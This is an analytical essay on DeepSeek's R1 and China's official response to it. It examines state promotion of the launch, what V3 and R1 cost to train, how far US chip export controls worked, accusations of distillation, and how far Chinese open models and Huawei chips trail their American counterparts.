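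Senior officials praised DeepSeek by name in March, when the national legislature met. The legislature's spokesman, Lou Qinjian, said DeepSeek represented the rise of a whole group of Chinese AI companies, and that its open-source approach had contributed "China's wisdom to the world" (Fan, 2025, *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach*).

Three days later CGTN, the state broadcaster, asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi about DeepSeek and competition with the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025). Wang listed DeepSeek as the latest in a series of national achievements that began with atomic bombs, missiles and satellites. "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," Wang said, adding that the "small yard, high fence" could not suppress innovation. Wang then said that science should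 not put up an "iron curtain", and offered to share the fruits of Chinese innovation with more countries. The comparison with the bomb is odd, because the state paid for the bomb and kept it secret. Lupano quotes an Italian article from the same day that follows this part of Wang's answer almost sentence by sentence, so the Italian edition was at least partly repeating what leaders said in Beijing.

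### Did the state organise the excitement?

The excitement suited Beijing so well that some American observers suspected the state of arranging it. Gregory Allen made the more careful case that the release was timed to discredit export controls. *What is DeepSeek?* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him as granting that the innovation was real and comparing the timing to the launch of Huawei's phone. His theory gives Beijing a motive but does not show that anyone in the government chose the date.

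The charge of "coordinated psyops", or psychological operations, is weaker. Lim attributes it to "analysts", but of the two people quoted, only Ray Wang used the word. The other, Deepika Giri of the market research firm IDC, found it hard to say whether the companies had timed their releases for the New Year, and thought China needed to reinforce its position in technology.

There is better evidence that the state promoted DeepSeek once R1 was out. *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* (Paul and Nellis, 2025) describes research by Graphika, an American company that tracks influence campaigns. Graphika found that Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spread coverage of the launch on X, Facebook, Instagram, Weibo and the Chinese news app Toutiao in the week before Nvidia's shares crashed. According to Graphika, a common theme was that a cheap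 and capable Chinese model threatened American dominance of AI. The company also found a video on a YouTube channel that behaved like part of a known influence campaign.

These findings show that the state took part in promoting R1, but not how much of the excitement the accounts caused. Embassies everywhere publicise their countries' successes. Graphika found that discussion on X rose only slightly after 20 January and much more from Friday 24 January, the day Marc Andreessen called R1 a gift to the world, presumably independently of the Chinese government.

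The order of events inside China also counts against a campaign directed from the top. Feng wrote his post on 26 January, and Weibo posts about DeepSeek peaked the next day. The Zhejiang officials followed on the 28th, partly to cool the mood, and the first *People's Daily* commentary came more than a week after that. This was late for Beijing's main newspaper if the government had planned a national celebration, and the paper then wrote mostly about private enterprise. Officials can also shape the mood through censorship, and the censors evidently let the celebration continue. Even so, the excitement was probably genuine. State accounts helped to spread it, and the Party then fitted it into its existing narrative.

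### Sputnik or the opposite of Sputnik

Andreessen's comparison with Sputnik was awkward for official writers because it flattered China but cast it as the Soviet Union. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a column in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhou (2025) reported the chatbot's answer that China had risen from "follower" in AI to "parallel runner" and even led in some areas, but that the inclusive nature of technology mattered more to history than competition did. Zhou saw "symbolic weight" in this answer as a synthesis of online discussion. A simpler explanation for its editorial tone is that Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

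By the summer of 2026 "DeepSeek moment" was a common expression, and official outlets disagreed about its meaning. In June, Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) discussed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model ranked second in the world on Code Arena, where users judge programming work without knowing which model produced it, and it cost about a sixth as much as comparable American models. The article explains that the term is modeled on "Sputnik moment" and describes a Chinese team with limited resources upsetting American assumptions about who is ahead. It predicts more such moments and says nothing can stop them.

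Two weeks later, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blamed the comparison on "certain Western analysts" with a Cold War mentality, although the Global Times article was on the same website. The article says that Sputnik stood for military rivalry and technology kept within hostile blocs, while the DeepSeek moment stands for shared progress, in a spirit that comes from thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony. As support, it cites statements by Xi on scientific cooperation, and those it dates are from 2022 and 2023. The statements are evidence of official policy, but not of what DeepSeek's engineers intended when they released R1 in 2025.

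The article's opening undercuts its message by listing AI among China's landmark breakthroughs alongside hypersonic systems, a field best known for missiles. The *People's Daily* commentaries of early 2025 showed a similar tension. One author wrote that China was building itself into a scientific and technological power, but not to compete for "global scientific and technological dominance".

A country may gain influence by giving useful things away. Liang had made a similar point about companies before R1. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity, quotes an interview in which he described open source as more a cultural practice than a business one and said that a company that does it "will have soft power".

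## Did R1 show that US chip controls had failed?

On 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's share price fell, the military commentator Chen Xi wrote on WeChat that American sanctions on advanced technology had "completely failed", according to Reuters. In a post quoted by Bloomberg, Hu Xijin wrote that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech" and put an "explosive question mark" over the American habit of investing more than anyone else.

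A stronger version of this argument is that the sanctions spurred China on. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, claims that the rules may be accelerating China's progress, because engineers who cannot get more chips learn to use the ones they have more efficiently. V3, the model underneath R1, is a good example. It sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, which sit on different chips, so the chips exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's H800 chips were slow at this, which gave its engineers more reason than a lab with better chips would have had to write DualPipe, a scheduling program that keeps the chips calculating while data is in transit. They reported that almost no time was lost.

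Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published the best-known reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that same month. He argued that better methods do not make chips less important. If a new method doubles efficiency, a company that planned to spend $100 million on a model still spends that much and gets a better one. American labs could use DeepSeek's methods too, and they had more chips to use them on. Amodei thought the most powerful AI would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and that the controls were meant to keep China from getting that many, not to keep it from getting tens of thousands. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier, but the argument about efficiency does not depend on trusting him.

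The celebrations fit badly with an answer Liang Wenfeng had given in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated. Asked about raising funds, he said that DeepSeek had never lacked money but was held back by the ban on shipping advanced chips.

People who say the controls failed may mean that the controls did not stop China from building a strong model, did not slow China down, or helped China. R1's existence proves the first claim. Whether the controls slowed China depends on what Chinese labs would have built with all the chips they wanted, which nobody can observe directly. The controls helped China only if the methods and chip factories that the shortage encouraged are worth more to the country than the chips it went without.

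### What V3 and R1 cost

The cost figure that impressed so many people comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rent of 2 dollars per hour:

| Stage of training V3 | H800 chip-hours | Cost in US dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | 238,000 |
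| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 5,576,000 |

DeepSeek stated plainly that the sum left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The sum is roughly what another company would have paid to rent the hardware for the final run if it already knew exactly what to do.

The figure is also for V3, although many people, including the Zhejiang officials, quoted it as R1's. In September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1, DeepSeek gave a separate figure of 294,000 dollars for training R1 on 512 H800s. This covers only the step from V3 to R1. The two figures add up to about 5.9 million dollars, so the mistake changed the total little. Treating the cost of a training run as the cost of developing a model was a more important mistake.

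The chip-hours themselves are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size and design would need about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that V3 fits the known relation between computing power and results. The estimate shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other but doesn't verify them, because, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

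V3 still took little compute to train for how well it performed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips. Most of the difference probably comes from the design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses.

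Amodei considered even this saving normal. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled were developed, and he judged that matching its performance would have taken about half their computing power, so a cost eight times lower would be on trend. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost "a few $10M's". Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million, so his claim is plausible, but he declined to give the exact number needed to check it. He conceded that this was the first time a Chinese company had been the one to demonstrate the expected saving, and he called this geopolitically significant.

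DeepSeek's hardware cost far more than the training run. Amodei cited a report that the company had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around a billion dollars, or some 180 times the widely quoted cost of the training run. He guessed that the largest American labs had only two or three times as many. The 50,000 figure came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. ChinaTalk gives the same number as the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, so the two sources share one estimate. If it is even roughly right, DeepSeek was not the poor outsider that the popular story described.

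### Chips that were legal when DeepSeek bought them

Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a modified version of the H100, the best chip of its generation. The H800 exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, but its computing power is nearly the same. A single H800 therefore does most AI work about as fast as an H100, and is slower only when many chips are used together.

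Opponents of the controls can rightly say that the 2022 rule was poor, since a chip that complied with it was good enough to train V3. Defenders can also rightly say that V3's success is little evidence about the stricter 2023 rules, because DeepSeek trained it on chips obtained before those rules banned them. Chips last for years, so DeepSeek could still use this stock more than a year after the ban. Any effect of the 2023 rules would mostly have shown up later, when Chinese labs needed more and newer chips.

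All this assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about which chips it used. Gregory Allen noted in testimony to Congress that the H100 has never been legal to sell in China, so a company that had used it would have good reason to hide it. He knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. According to Amodei, DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, a weaker model that was still legal. Any H100s among them must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules. None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V3 on banned chips.

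### The distillation charge

DeepSeek may have depended on American models as well as American chips. *Flying high* reported in early 2025 that OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, in breach of OpenAI's terms of service. If so, part of R1's ability came from expensive American research, and its low cost would be weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab could do alone. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers.

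In the Nature paper and its exchanges with the paper's reviewers, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models, and that V3 may have learned from them, but said this was incidental. This explanation is reasonable, since the web contained a lot of ChatGPT text by 2024, but it is hard for outsiders to test without DeepSeek's training data or OpenAI's evidence.

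By late 2026 the American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and this seemed to slow Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards. This is one anonymous source's account of one company, and it cannot show what DeepSeek did two years earlier. But if the safeguards did contribute to the delay, Zhipu was relying at least partly on other companies' models.

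### Chinese open models after R1

Other Chinese companies soon followed R1, which suggests that it was not a single lucky success. The timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, has eight entries before R1, of which two are Chinese, both from DeepSeek. Of the nine entries after R1, up to August 2026, eight are Chinese and one is American, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The eight Chinese models come from Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz.

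Amodei wrote in January 2025 that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Several companies could still make them nearly two years later, which counts against that forecast.

American companies keep their best models closed, however, so leading in open models is not the same as leading in AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, from the release of the first closed model to the release of an open model's weights with an equal score on a combined index of tests. R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview of o1, which was released on 12 September 2024. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open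 model had been released.

The gap has narrowed since R1 on these figures, but other measurements conflict with them. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Open models were later four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the highest estimate, a gap that has always been between six and 18 months.

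Even by the longer estimates, the controls did not leave China hopelessly behind. But a steady gap of a few months does not show that the controls had no effect, because without them Chinese labs might have caught up or gone ahead. The gap could also be steady because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and so follow them at a fairly constant distance.

### How short of chips is China?

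The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference between the models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many Huawei chips that would run. They estimated the data centre's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The uncertainty range is 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

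Huawei cannot easily close the gap with Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies these two differences and estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power in total. The paper says export controls limit the things Huawei would most need to expand.

DeepSeek has nevertheless begun to use Huawei's chips. In July 2026 someone leaked the minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese supply of hardware. He was cautiously hopeful about training models on Huawei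 chips, which the investors asked about more than anything else. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek still preferred American chips that it was not supposed to have.

Other Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which the controls long allowed. A new US rule began to restrict this on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to five countries where officials fear diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore.

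Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm, but it also has a reason to reassure its investors. The forecast suggests that Kimi succeeded partly because of a gap in the controls, which weakens the case that its success showed the controls did not matter.

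The controls have probably slowed China, though nobody knows by how much. Liang said in 2024 that he was short of chips, and the behaviour of DeepSeek and Moonshot since then fits that. The new rule offers a better test than R1 did. If Chinese models are still about three months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that access to American chips makes much difference. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months. But even a gap that size would be hard to attribute to the rule, because American labs are also restricting distillation.

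### Did the shortage help?

The claim that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive is partly true. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company studied new designs to get stronger models out of "limited resources", and DualPipe clearly compensates for the H800's slow connections. But another of DeepSeek's most important inventions, multi-head latent attention, began differently. According to Liang, a young researcher who had been reviewing how attention mechanisms had developed thought of designing an alternative, and a team then spent months making it work. The method compresses the information a model stores about text it has already processed, reducing the memory needed for this to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. Amodei also thought that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations and that its engineers were just very talented.

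American labs, which had plenty of chips, also cut costs during these years. Showing that scarcity gave China an advantage would require evidence that Chinese labs became more efficient faster than American ones did. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best for the same result. He attributed half of this gap to their models and training and half to their data. V3 suggests that DeepSeek closed much of the gap within months, but the company might have done so with more chips too.

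China's chip industry is better evidence that the controls failed. Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for the boost its controls gave Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, and that analysts at Bernstein thought its share could fall to about 8 percent. But Beijing caused part of that fall by telling Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and having customs officers stop Nvidia's H200 at the border, though many of those companies still wanted Nvidia's products. A government so determined to build its own chip industry might have protected it even without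 American controls.

A protected industry also has to make enough chips to replace the foreign ones. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei's supply of fast memory, its worst bottleneck, to rise from 1/73 of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1/11 in 2028. But it expects Nvidia to get further ahead over the same period in what each chip can do with its memory. Huawei's main hope of catching up there is a way of stacking circuits on top of one another, and the first AI chip to use it is not due until 2030.
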